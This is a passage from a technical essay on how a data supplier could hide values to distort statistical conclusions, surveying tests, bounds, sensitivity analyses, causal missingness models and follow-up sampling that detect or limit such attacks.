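If the visible entries follow the target distribution under every mask, as the theorem on the global maximum requires, then the data are compatible, because the target is a single distribution that accounts for all of them. So no test of MCAR can detect an attack that meets this condition exactly, however many records there are.

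#### Measuring incompatibility

Compatibility is easy to test when the table has some complete rows. For each other mask, the modeller compares the observed values with the same columns in the complete rows, adjusting for the number of comparisons. The manufacturer's table needs only one comparison, of X, which shows no difference.

Without complete rows, the problem is harder, because data can agree on the variables that any two masks share and still not fit any single distribution. Berrett and Samworth describe three normal variables, A, B and C, with at most two visible in any row. Each variable has the same distribution wherever it appears. The correlation is 0.71 between A and C and between B and C, but −0.71 between A and B. If a single distribution had these correlations, the variance of A + B − 1.41C would be about −1.41, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

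Their test uses an incompatibility index between 0 and 1, which is the smallest share of the data we would have to set aside, under every mask, to make the rest compatible. The index is 0 for the manufacturer's original attack. For the attack that hides 375 yes-yes entries, it is 0.8, because only 20% of workers in the complete rows handled the solvent, compared with all workers in the rows with gaps. For discrete data, software can calculate the index by linear programming and use simulated datasets to judge how large it would be by chance. With enough data, the test detects any incompatible discrete distribution.

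### Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

A likelihood fit requires only MAR, not MCAR. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the fit to the visible data can't distinguish MAR from MNAR. Some software appears to test for the difference by fitting a model in which the hidden values affect the chance that they are missing, then checking whether that effect differs from zero, but this test also relies on the fit to the visible data.

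Any model of incomplete data has two parts: the joint distribution of the mask and the visible entries, and the distribution of the hidden entries given both. The data can directly test only the first. Molenberghs and colleagues keep the first part of an MNAR model and replace the second with one that makes the data MAR, which leaves the fit to the visible data unchanged.

When only one column is incomplete, we make the replacement by dividing the rows with gaps, for each value of X, in the same proportions as the complete rows. This gives the following counts for the manufacturer's table.

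| X, Y | Complete rows | Hidden, in truth | Hidden, in the MAR counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| yes, no | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| no, yes | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| no, no | 100 | 300 | 150 |

In the true account, a yes-yes pair has probability 0.4 and stays visible 25% of the time, so complete yes-yes rows make up 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 of the table. In the counterpart, the pair has probability 0.25 and stays visible 40% of the time, which also gives 0.1. In both accounts, the other three kinds of complete row each have probability 0.1, and each kind of row with a gap has probability 0.3. The two accounts therefore fit the data equally well, although the correlation is 0.6 in the true account and zero in the counterpart.

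A MAR model can match any table of this kind perfectly, so no test on the table can reject MAR. The table has six kinds of visible row, four complete and two with only X, and their shares must add up to one, which leaves five free numbers. A MAR model has five parameters to match them, three for the shares of the four pairs and two for the chance of hiding Y at each value of X. An MCAR model has only four, because its chance of hiding Y is the same at both values of X. That difference of one is the single degree of freedom in Little's test.

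#### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no general test of the visible data can detect whether the supplier hid values because of what they were. This doesn't make the MAR account true, or even plausible. A modeller may have good reasons to prefer one account, but they come from knowledge outside the table, such as facts about the supplier, the workers or the solvent.

In a Slovenian survey, the estimates depended heavily on this choice. A month before a plebiscite on independence, interviewers asked people whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. The government had decided to count staying at home as a no. An analysis with nine models of the missing answers estimated the share of people who would turn out and vote yes at between about 74% and 89%. Four of these models fit the observed counts perfectly but filled in the missing answers very differently.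 All four have the same MAR counterpart, which gives 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for MAR as a sensible main analysis. It may be sensible for a survey in which people didn't know or didn't answer, but the case is different when a supplier chose which values to hide. The analysts could tell which estimate was closest only because the country later held the vote.

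### What remains testable

The theorem concerns MAR in general. Narrower assumptions about the gaps can have consequences that the visible data contradict.

Suppose that age is always visible and that both the solvent and illness columns have gaps. If the gaps depend only on age, then among workers of the same age with a visible solvent entry, the share exposed should be the same whether or not the illness entry is visible. The modeller can check this. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) proves that this stricter form of MAR, in which gaps depend only on columns without gaps, is testable when at least two columns are incomplete, but not when only one is. Even when the assumption is testable, the data can refute it but cannot confirm it.

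*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) extends such tests to assumptions in which one gap may influence another. In one example, two yes-or-no columns both have gaps. The first column's gaps are random, and the second's depend only on what is visible in the first. This model has seven parameters, while the visible table has eight free numbers, which leaves one restriction to test. The paper also describes MNAR models that fit any visible data perfectly. One of these assumes that no value directly affects whether it is missing. The manufacturer violated that assumption, and in many cases no test can detect the violation.

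#### The shape of the distribution

A modeller who knows what the full data should look like can test more. If the values in Berrett and Samworth's example are an instrument's measurement errors, which should follow a normal curve, the absence of negative values is obvious. Similarly, one attack on a Gaussian correlation left an empty band through the middle of the scatter plot, where a normal distribution would be densest.

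*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) explains that a parametric assumption may allow a modeller to distinguish MAR from MNAR, but that the data can't then show whether the assumption holds. An oddly shaped distribution might mean that the supplier hid values, or just that the variable was never normal. Evidence for the assumed shape has to come from elsewhere, and old measurements from the same instrument would help.

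#### Columns that stay visible

Tampering is often easiest to detect in the columns where the supplier hid nothing. In the earlier example with stained gloves (W) and sick leave (Z), Little's statistic is again zero because the averages of W and Z don't differ between masks. But W and Z are correlated only in the rows with gaps. The difference, 0.64, is more than ten standard errors, so a test that compares covariances would easily detect it.

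Comparing covariances also exposes one of the simple attacks on regression. The predictor and outcome in that attack had a correlation of 0.2, and the adversary deleted the predictor's value in the 8% of rows where the product of the two was largest. For the slope in the remaining rows to be zero, the products in the 8% must average 0.2/0.08 = 2.5. The outcome's variance must then be at least 2.5 in those rows and at most 0.87 in the others. Little's test would miss this difference because the outcome averages zero in both groups, but comparing variances would easily detect it in a table of 1,000 rows.

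Little proposed a second statistic that includes covariances, but *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices* (2024) found that it always rejected MCAR in simulations with skewed data, even when MCAR was true. The paper's own tests compare both means and covariances and controlled false alarms much better. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) found that Little's original test also raises too many false alarms when data are not normal, so some of its apparent successes are probably not real. That paper's newer test usually outperformed Little's. However, when the largest values went missing, all the tests compared lost power as the share of missing values grew.

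These tests take little effort to run. BLAMM, the method behind the attacks on regressions, has no penalty for making the other columns look different between masks, so it gave the adversary no incentive to pass them. An adversary could add such a penalty. The manufacturer could also use the repaired attack, which hides Y and Z and passes all these tests.

### Independent data

Fresh data from another source don't have this weakness, because the supplier doesn't choose what they include. Checking against them works the same way whether the supplier added false records or hid true ones.

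Suppose an auditor draws workers at random, finds out whether each handled the solvent and whether each fell ill, and tests whether the two are related. For yes-or-no data with a correlation of $\rho$, by the usual approximation, a test at the 5% level needs about $7.85/\rho^2$ workers to have an 80% chance of finding the link. With the true correlation of 0.6, that is 22 workers. A small survey could therefore expose a false model, whether the modeller fitted it to 1,000 records or 100,000.

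The number rises quickly for weaker links.

| True correlation | KL divergence from truth to target, per row | Workers needed for one known link | Workers needed to check 55 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.193 | 22 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 0.046 | 87 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 785 | 1,730 |

The last column is for an auditor who has 11 variables and doesn't know which of the 55 pairs the adversary tampered with. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor has to demand stronger evidence for each pair, which roughly doubles the sample size needed.

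The KL divergence between the true and false models explains the pattern. The auditor's test roughly compares how well the two models fit the fresh rows. With $n$ rows, twice the expected difference in log-likelihood is $2n$ times the KL divergence. This must reach about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detection, so $n$ must be about 3.9 divided by the KL divergence. By keeping the divergence within its bound β, the adversary sets a minimum on the number of complete rows the auditor needs. For β = 0.001, that minimum is almost 4,000.

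The auditor must also record exposure and illness for the same workers, since the false model matches the overall rate of each. The fresh sample must come from the same population as the supplier's. If the auditor surveys a plant with better ventilation, a weaker link between exposure and illness there is little evidence of what the manufacturer hid.

Sometimes the modeller already has a second source of data. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 records come from a clinic that hides nothing, and the manufacturer applies its rule only to its own 500, leaving 200 of them complete. The correlation is 0.6 in the clinic's records and zero in the manufacturer's complete records, a difference of more than seven standard errors. A modeller who pools the records without first comparing the two sources could miss this difference.

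### Scores on held-out rows

Machine-learning practitioners usually judge a model by its predictions on rows they kept out of the fit. If those rows come from the same supplier, this check cannot detect an exact attack. Any complete rows from the manufacturer that the modeller sets aside will look like a sample from the false model, so the false model predicts them better than the true one does. False records spread through the table would have the same effect.

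Held-out rows from a trusted source are a better test, but the score can still be a weak signal. In its regression experiments, *Exploiting the Data Gap* holds out 10% or 20% of each dataset, with no values hidden and out of the adversary's reach. It compares the model fitted to the complete data with the adversary's target, which omits one strong predictor.

| Dataset | Score | Complete-data model | Adversary's target |
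|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | Normalised squared error | 0.424 | 0.594 |
| Diabetes | Normalised squared error | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| Wine | Accuracy | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| German credit | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Only the housing result would worry most modellers. The error rises by 40%, because income is by far the best predictor of house prices. When the modeller handled missing values in the way the attack was designed for, the error was 0.58 or 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.48 when the same number of values were removed at random. The modeller would still need to know roughly what error to expect, since 0.59 doesn't look suspicious by itself.

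In the wine data, the difference in accuracy is two or three bottles out of about 1,300, far less than the random variation in that score. Accuracy measures only whether each prediction falls on the right side of a threshold, and the other measurements can largely make up for the missing effect of alcohol. In one case, the modeller deleted rows when the adversary had expected mean imputation, and accuracy under attack was 0.737, slightly higher than with the complete data.

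The model's accuracy on the 1,300 trusted held-out wines does not reveal the attack, but the modeller could expose it by refitting the model on those wines alone and looking at alcohol's coefficient. In the complete training data, which had four times as many wines, that coefficient was about 14 standard errors from zero, so in the held-out wines it should be about seven.

This can fail when there are too few trusted rows. The credit dataset had only 100 held-out rows, so its target coefficient would be about 1.2 standard errors from zero. The modeller would need several times as many trusted rows to detect it reliably.

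### Discarding harmful rows

Data-valuation methods use a clean validation set to score each training row for usefulness, and the modeller then discards the lowest-scoring rows. The methods were designed to deal with false or mislabelled records. *Exploiting the Data Gap* tested two of them against an attack built for modellers who delete incomplete rows, but the modellers in this test used mean imputation. The researchers scored the rows after imputation because they knew of no valuation method that could handle missing values.

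KNN-Shapley, which the researchers used on the housing data, estimates how much each row improves a nearest-neighbour prediction of the clean rows, averaged over the possible orders of adding rows. After the modeller discarded 30% of the data, or about 5,000 rows, income became statistically significant again, which met the researchers' criterion for a successful defence. But the fitted coefficients were still six to seven times closer to the adversary's target than to the true values, so the modeller would have found an effect but badly misjudged the model.

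LAVA scores rows by how much they contribute to the distance between the training data and the clean data. It did not work on the wine data, where the average p-value for alcohol was still close to 0.1 after the modeller discarded half the rows.

The housing result is a partial exception to the claim that standard defences don't apply, and so are robust estimators, which help modestly against omission. Neither would justify trusting a dataset with unexplained gaps.

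Discarding rows can help even when every row is true, as the manufacturer's table shows. The modeller could drop 75 of each mixed pair from the 400 complete rows, leaving 100 of each matching pair and 25 of each mixed one. That restores the correlation of 0.6 but discards 150 genuine records. After the forging attack, discarding 600 of the 800 mixed pairs would restore the same correlation and leave 1,000 rows instead of 250. In either case, the modeller has to know how many mixed pairs there should be. A large enough clean sample would provide that number, but the modeller could then use the same sample to estimate the link between solvent and illness directly.

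## Limits on what may be concluded from data with unexplained gaps

Tests on the supplied data cannot rule out an attack, and the modeller may have no independent data to check against. Some conclusions still hold however the supplier chose the gaps. To find them, the modeller fills the gaps in every possible way and reports the full range of results.

### Filling the gaps in every possible way

Of the manufacturer's 1,000 workers, 500 handled the solvent. The statistician can see that 100 of these fell ill and 100 did not, but the other 300 illness entries are blank. If none of the 300 fell ill, the illness rate among exposed workers is 100 in 500, or 0.2. If all 300 did, it is 0.8. The same limits apply to the unexposed workers, so the difference between the two rates is between −0.6 and 0.6.

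Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. Let $v$ be the share of illness entries that are visible among workers with a given $X$. Then

$$P(Y=\text{yes}\mid X)=v\,P(Y=\text{yes}\mid X,\text{visible})+(1-v)\,P(Y=\text{yes}\mid X,\text{hidden}).$$

The data determine every quantity on the right except the last probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The range for each rate is therefore as wide as the share of hidden entries, here 0.6, and the range for the difference is 1.2 wide. Collecting more records with the same share of gaps doesn't narrow these ranges.

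These worst-case bounds always contain the true value for the complete data if the visible values are correct and the supplier has not withheld whole records without trace. A modeller generalising beyond the 1,000 workers must also account for sampling error. The table gives the bounds for several of the earlier hiding rules.

| What the manufacturer hides | True difference | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|
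| Illness in 300 yes-yes and 300 no-no rows | 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Illness in 375 yes-yes rows | 0.6 | −0.15 to 0.6 |
| Both columns in 300 yes-yes and 300 no-no rows | 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Illness in a random 600 rows | 0.6 | −0.36 to 0.84 |
| Illness in 50 yes-yes and 50 no-no rows, with rates of 55% and 45% | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

In every attack in the table, the true value lies at the upper edge of the range. The manufacturer hid only entries that supported the link, so filling the gaps with the true entries gives the most extreme result. Random gaps remove evidence both for and against the link, which leaves the true value well inside the range.

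The range measures the adversary's power. For each value in it, a supplier could have started with data in which that value was the true difference, hidden as many entries as are missing, and produced exactly the table that the modeller received. Doubling the share of missing entries in each group doubles the width of the range.

In the third row, a blank record could belong to either group. The most extreme difference in illness rates comes from splitting the 600 workers with blank records equally between the groups, which gives 0.6 again. Manski's formula for this case puts each illness rate between 0.125 and 0.875. Subtracting those limits gives a range of −0.75 to 0.75, which is too wide because it counts the same 600 workers as all exposed and all unexposed.

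Data from several suppliers can narrow the range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, imagines three clinicians whose records put a survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups of patients have the same survival rate, that rate must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. Combining sources this way is safer than pooling their rows, because a supplier who only hides values can widen its own range but can't make it exclude the true rate, so conclusions from the other sources still hold. The modeller must defend the assumption that the rates are equal. If the ranges don't overlap and sampling error can't explain the gap, that assumption is wrong or someone has altered the data.

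### Measurements with no known limit

Illness is recorded as yes or no, so the modeller knows the most extreme values that could be missing. An income or a pollution reading may have no such limits, and then a single missing value leaves the mean unbounded. If the modeller can justify a lowest and a highest possible value, the range of possible means is as wide as the difference between them multiplied by the share of values that are missing. On a scale from 0 to 10 with 5% of values missing, the range is half a point wide.

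A median can be bounded without such a limit as long as fewer than half the values are missing. Suppose the supplier hides the largest tenth of a standard normal column. As far as the analyst can tell, the hidden values could all lie below the visible ones or all above them, so the full column's median must fall between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the visible values, which are about −0.25 and 0. The true median is 0, again at the edge of this range.

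Regression slopes are harder to bound. The range consists of every slope that could result from filling in the missing values, and Manski notes that computing it can be a considerable challenge even for ordinary least squares. If the hidden values have no limit, a single one may be enough to reverse the slope's sign.

### Gaps that someone has already filled

A supplier may impute the missing values before delivery, so the modeller receives a complete table with no record of which values were missing. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that the modeller can often still bound a population parameter if they know the largest share of values that could be wrong.

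The working paper *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) applies the method to American household incomes. The Census Bureau imputed incomes for households that did not respond fully, and its published figures mixed these with real answers. At most 12.1% of households had imputed incomes. According to the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989. If every imputed income could be wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%, and the median income anywhere from about $22,000 to $37,300.

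That range for the share is 24.2 points wide, twice the share of imputed values, because a modeller without the mask must allow for wrong values both below and above $30,000. With the mask, the modeller could set the imputed values aside, and the range would be 12.1 points wide. A modeller should therefore ask for the table with its gaps left open, or at least for a list of the filled cells.

### How strong the selection must be

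Worst-case bounds hold whatever rule the supplier used to hide values. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strongly the gaps depend on the hidden values, then relaxes that limit until the conclusion fails.

An early example concerned smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between them. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that, to account for the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found plausible.

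*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) applies a similar idea to missing data. Its model assumes that, once we know whether a worker handled the solvent, also learning whether the worker is ill changes the odds that the illness entry is visible by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. With Λ = 1 the data are MAR, and with no limit on Λ we are back at the worst case.

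We can work this out for the 1,000 records. Among exposed workers, the odds of a visible entry are 200 to 300. Let $h$ be the share of the 300 hidden workers who fell ill. For healthy exposed workers, the odds are then 100 to $300(1-h)$. Dividing these by the overall odds gives $1/(2(1-h))$, which must not exceed Λ, so $h$ is at most $1-1/(2Λ)$. The limit for ill workers is looser. By symmetry, the share of hidden unexposed workers who fell ill is at least $1/(2Λ)$. Adding the visible workers gives

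$$|\text{difference}|\;\le\;0.6\left(1-\frac1Λ\right).$$

| Λ | Range for the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| no limit | −0.6 to 0.6 |

Suppose the statistician wants to conclude that the solvent changes the risk of illness by less than ten points. That conclusion fails once Λ reaches 1.2, a very mild departure from MAR. This would happen if 175 of the 300 hidden exposed workers were ill, instead of 150, and 125 of the hidden unexposed workers were ill.

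A positive finding can be much more robust. If the manufacturer had hidden 600 illness entries at random, the complete rows would have shown rates of 80% and 20%, and the data would be compatible with no difference only if Λ were at least 3.5.

#### Choosing the factor

Λ can't be estimated from the data, so someone has to choose it. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the log odds ratio of death for patients with missing records compared with the rest, and relies on subject-matter experts to set its range. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) limits the hidden outcomes instead. In its example, if the risk among people with missing outcomes is between a third and three times the visible risk, the effect is between 0.04 and 0.29, and therefore above zero,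 even if every gap is informative.

Such judgements are suited to data that are missing because patients move house or stop answering the telephone. A doctor may know why patients drop out but not what a supplier chose to hide. The manufacturer showed every mixed pair, so no finite Λ is large enough to cover its rule for hiding data. Even a factor of 3, which seems generous, gives a range that misses the truth by 20 points.

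It is better to base Λ on a verified limit on what the supplier controlled. In the earlier income survey, for example, the limits give every entry between a 60% and an 85% chance of being visible. These chances correspond to odds of 1.5 and 5.7, so Λ is at most their ratio, 3.8, whatever rule the supplier used. Ma and colleagues show that their model of realisable contamination includes such sensitivity conditions.

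The analysis must also let the selection differ between exposed and unexposed workers. If we assume that hidden workers were more likely to be ill than visible ones, with the same odds ratio in both groups, the two estimated illness rates rise together and their difference stays at zero, whatever the odds ratio. But the manufacturer hid ill workers in the exposed group and healthy workers in the unexposed group. *Markov-Restricted Analysis of Randomized Trials with Non-Monotone Missing Binary Outcomes* (2021) gives each arm of a trial its own sensitivity parameter and finds that the results depend heavily on the two values chosen.

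#### Reporting the breaking point

A modeller who doesn't want to defend a particular factor can report the least selection that would overturn the conclusion and let readers judge. Ober-Reynolds, in *Robustness to missing data*, calls this the breakdown point, and measures selection by how far the distribution of incomplete observations diverges from that of complete ones. Ober-Reynolds proposes reporting an estimate of the breakdown point with a lower confidence limit, because the estimate is subject to sampling error.

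These methods can separate strong findings from weak ones in real data. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to Missing Data Assumptions*, examined earnings in the US census. Their finding that the wage return to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 held under fairly large departures from missing at random (MAR), except among the lowest earners. Conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to such departures.

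### Modelling the missingness mechanism

The modeller can try to learn the actual mechanism instead of allowing for many. Mohan, Pearl and Tian introduced missingness graphs for this purpose in 2013. A missingness graph is a causal graph with an extra node for each incomplete column, which records whether the column's value is visible. Arrows point to that node from whatever influences whether the value is missing.

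If the graph is right, the modeller can sometimes undo the selection by weighting each complete row by one over its chance of being complete. This is easy for the earlier attack on row deletion, in which the manufacturer blanked workers' ages. The solvent and illness columns had no gaps, so the modeller can see that a quarter of matching pairs and all mixed pairs kept their ages. Weighting the matching pairs by 4 and the mixed pairs by 1 restores the original counts of 400 for each kind of matching pair and 100 for each kind of mixed pair.

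The original attack defeats this method. Illness there influences whether illness is visible, which statisticians call self-masking or self-censoring. The modeller can't calculate how often ill workers lost their entries without knowing how many workers were ill. A modeller who draws an arrow only from the solvent gives every complete row the same weight and reconstructs the earlier MAR counterpart, which has no link.

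Methods that rule out self-masking also rule out what this adversary needs. Suppose the chance of hiding illness depends only on the solvent, the chance of hiding the solvent depends only on illness, and the two decisions are otherwise independent. The data are MNAR, but the chance that a row stays complete is the product of a factor that depends only on the solvent and a factor that depends only on illness. The odds ratio in the complete rows therefore equals the true odds ratio.

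#### m-LiNGAM

In *Discovering Linear Non-Gaussian Models for All Categories of Missing Data*, Ceriscioli, Shimizu and Mohan extend LiNGAM, a standard causal method, to incomplete data. LiNGAM assumes linear effects, independent non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. Their version, m-LiNGAM, adds three assumptions about the gaps: a gap in one column doesn't cause a gap in another, a column's values don't directly cause its own gaps, and the probability of a gap is a logistic function of a weighted sum of its causes. They prove that, under these assumptions, the causal graph and the effect sizes can be recovered from unlimited data.

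In tests on 100 random graphs with five variables, two of which had gaps, m-LiNGAM made an average of 0.59 errors per graph with 5,000 rows of data, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. LiNGAM after row deletion averaged 2.69 errors with 5,000 rows but only 1.28 with 300. It did worse with more data because the distortions became large enough, relative to the noise, for the software to report them as effects.

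The gaps in these tests were not designed to deceive, and an adversary could easily break the assumptions while still using a logistic curve. A suitable curve based on the solvent and illness columns can hide 94% of yes-yes entries and almost nothing else, which is nearly the same as the 375-entry attack. The protection comes from the assumption that there is no self-masking, which a supplier who has seen the illness column can violate.

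#### MissNODAG and deep generative models

*MissNODAG* (Sethuraman, Nabi and Fekri, 2026) drops the requirement for linear effects and allows feedback loops. It models the causal equations with neural networks and uses expectation-maximization to fit both the causal graph and the missingness mechanism.

The method restricts the search to graphs without self-masking and without "colluders", in which a variable and its own missingness indicator both influence whether another variable is missing. Earlier work had shown that the joint distribution of the data and the mask is recoverable under a missingness graph if and only if the graph meets these two conditions. With those restrictions, further conditions and a suitable penalty on extra arrows, the best-scoring graph is equivalent to the true one in large samples. This guarantee requires finding the graph with the highest score, which the software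 can't be sure of doing. The method did well in experiments that included an intervention on every variable, but few modellers who depend on a supplier's records have such data.

Against a self-masking adversary, such a method would search among the wrong mechanisms. In the manufacturer's table, a graph with random gaps and no arrow from solvent to illness fits the visible data perfectly, so any penalty on extra arrows favours it.

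Other deep generative models also fit one network to the data and another to the pattern of gaps. Making the second network more flexible doesn't solve the problem. If it can represent both an MNAR account and its MAR counterpart, the data can't show which is right, so the result depends on the form of the networks, their starting values or a penalty. An adversary who knows the software can choose a missingness mechanism for which these features lead to the wrong result.

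### Searching for damaging gaps in advance

A modeller can also find out beforehand which gaps would do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues built a tool called SAVAGE that attacks a machine-learning pipeline with structured errors, including missing values.

SAVAGE needs a training table and a test set. It looks for rules such as "blank this column in most rows where these columns fall within these ranges". It starts with rules that depend on one column, keeps the most damaging, and adds another column to each. For every candidate rule, it tunes the ranges and the probability of blanking a value, rerunning the whole pipeline each time. Unlike BLAMM, it needs no derivatives, so it also works with decision trees and automated data-cleaning tools.

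Hiding less than 10% of the values in a single column lowered the area under the curve (AUC) for most cleaning methods on most of the datasets, usually by more than 0.05. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Hiding 30% usually lowered it by more than 0.15. Methods that learn how to clean the data generally did better than mean imputation, and random forests were less affected than single decision trees or neural networks.

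The search found weaknesses that a benchmark with hand-written rules had missed. On a diabetes dataset, the model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.95 with complete data. Hiding 30% by the benchmark's rule lowered it to 0.87. SAVAGE's rule, which targeted people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, lowered it to 0.36. The benchmark did not include rules that depend on the outcome. The regressions after row deletion showed that an adversary would choose such rules.

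The missing values also made error bars less reliable. Conformal prediction gives each prediction an interval that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. When that rate was set to 80% and 20% to 24% of values were missing, the intervals contained the true outcome only 71% of the time. A version designed to handle missing values reached 74%.

With 10% of rows corrupted, SAVAGE reduced a logistic regression's AUC to 0.58, while two leading data-poisoning attacks, which edit values, left it at 0.79 and 0.83. The poisoning attacks were not designed for tables that pass through a cleaning tool, and a forger with the same search method might do better, so this result doesn't show that hiding data is more powerful than forging it.

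Before accepting a supplier's data, a modeller could search for harmful patterns of missing values in an older, trusted table with the same columns. One such search took under 20 minutes on 30,000 mortgage records, and patterns found in a 1% sample of 3.2 million records were about as harmful in the full set. To look for attacks on a causal conclusion, the modeller would replace the accuracy score with the coefficient of interest. The results would show which columns and groups most need an explanation for their gaps. They wouldn't prove that a pipeline is safe, because the search covers only simple rules and may miss the worst of them.

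### Are worst-case ranges too wide to use?

In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of survey non-response. By 1977 Cochran had downplayed the idea because the resulting errors were too large for the analysis to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on causal effects because they often include zero.

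That complaint is partly about a different problem, which is that nobody can observe the same worker both with and without the solvent. Half of the potential outcomes in a causal analysis are therefore always missing, and the range for the effect on a yes-or-no outcome is always one unit wide, even if the table has no gaps. The ranges in this section are for the difference in illness rates between two groups of workers, and they shrink to a point as the gaps disappear. In the example with rates of 55% and 45%, the range of −0.1 to 0.1 doesn't show whether the solvent is harmful, but it rules out a difference of more than ten points among these workers.

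Manski replies to Cochran's objection with his "law of decreasing credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. On this view, a wide range is an accurate account of what the data establish, and a narrower one depends on further assumptions. This argument is convincing when the data supplier has a stake in the result, because the assumption usually used to narrow the range, missing at random (MAR), is about the supplier's own conduct.

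A decision is still possible when the range is wide. Manski recommends choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one. Suppose the solvent causes whatever difference exists, and a regulator values the cost of removing it at 0.1 illnesses per exposed worker. If the effect could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, the maximum regret is 0.7 for removing the solvent and 0.5 for keeping it, so the regulator should keep it. But if toxicologists can rule out that the solvent prevents illness, the range becomes 0 to 0.6. The maximum regret for removing it falls to 0.1, while that for keeping it is still 0.5. The regulator should now remove the solvent, and the assumption that changed the decision doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty.

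A more serious problem is that some adversaries only need to create doubt. The manufacturer had to hide at least 375 illness entries to make a likelihood fit show no link, but it only has to hide 300 to make the worst-case range reach zero, for example those in 300 of the yes-yes rows. A cautious modeller would then report that the data are inconclusive, which may be enough for a manufacturer that wants to keep using the solvent.

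When a supplier's data has unexplained gaps, a regulator could take the end of the range that is least favourable to the supplier. This rule recovers the true difference of 0.6 exactly under the manufacturer's attacks, because those attacks leave the true value at that end of the range. For an honest supplier with 600 random gaps, the rule gives 0.84, so it is fair only if honest suppliers have some way to show how their gaps arose.

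## Recovering hidden values and proving that no record was withheld

A modeller who can obtain even a few of the hidden values can often do much better than a worst-case range.

### Following up a random sample of the gaps

In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a method, now called double sampling, for dealing with people who don't answer postal surveys. The survey team draws a random sample of these people and makes an expensive effort to interview everyone in it. Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between letters and interviews, as Coppock, Gerber and colleagues explain in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017).

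Looking up a random sample of the hidden values works very well against the manufacturer. In the original attack, every hidden illness entry matches the solvent entry in its row. If illness and solvent were unrelated, as in the fitted model, a hidden entry would match only half the time. If the statistician looks up the true values for ten randomly chosen gaps, all ten will match, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024 under the fitted model.

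Ten hidden values are also enough for the weaker effect, where 55% of exposed workers and 45% of the rest fall ill. The manufacturer hides only 100 entries in this case, and again they all match. An auditor using a fresh random sample would need about 785 workers to find the same link. Following up on the missing entries takes far fewer because the manufacturer's choice of what to hide has concentrated the evidence against its model there.

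The adversary can dilute this evidence only by hiding more. Suppose a share $H$ of the rows have gaps, the visible rows match half the time and the true correlation is $\rho$. For the whole table to come out right, the hidden entries must match at a rate of $\tfrac12+\rho/(2H)$. By the same approximation as for fresh data, the modeller then needs about

$$\frac{7.85\,H^2}{\rho^2}$$

recovered values. For a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8 if a tenth of the rows have gaps and about 200 if half of them do.

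#### Correcting the estimate

The recovered values also repair the estimate. Let $n_1$ be the number of complete rows, $n_0$ the number with gaps and $n$ the total. If $\bar y_1$ is the average in the complete rows and $\bar y_{01}$ the average in the follow-up sample, the combined estimate is

$$\bar y=\frac{n_1\bar y_1+n_0\bar y_{01}}{n}.$$

Let $y$ be 1 when solvent and illness match and 0 otherwise. $y$ averages 0.5 in the manufacturer's complete rows and 1 in the recovered ones, so the estimate is (400 × 0.5 + 600 × 1)/1,000 = 0.8. This is the true share of matching pairs, and it gives the true correlation of 0.6.

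If the modeller recovers $k$ values, with standard deviation $s$, the standard error for these 1,000 workers is about

$$\frac{n_0}{n}\,s\,\sqrt{\frac1k-\frac1{n_0}}.$$

Before the follow-up, the safest planning value is $s=0.5$, the largest possible for yes-or-no data. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 then requires recovering the values in about 113 of the 600 gaps. With only 100 gaps, recovering 14 values is enough to estimate it to within 0.05.

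The formula breaks down if every recovered value matches, because $s$ is then zero and so the standard error appears to be zero too. If ten out of ten match, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the hidden entries match, and therefore that the correlation is at least 0.29. With fifty out of fifty, the lower bound on the correlation rises to 0.53.

#### A survey of nurses

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a large example. Researchers wrote to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania, and only 27% and 39%, respectively, replied. They then chose 1,300 of the nonrespondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%.

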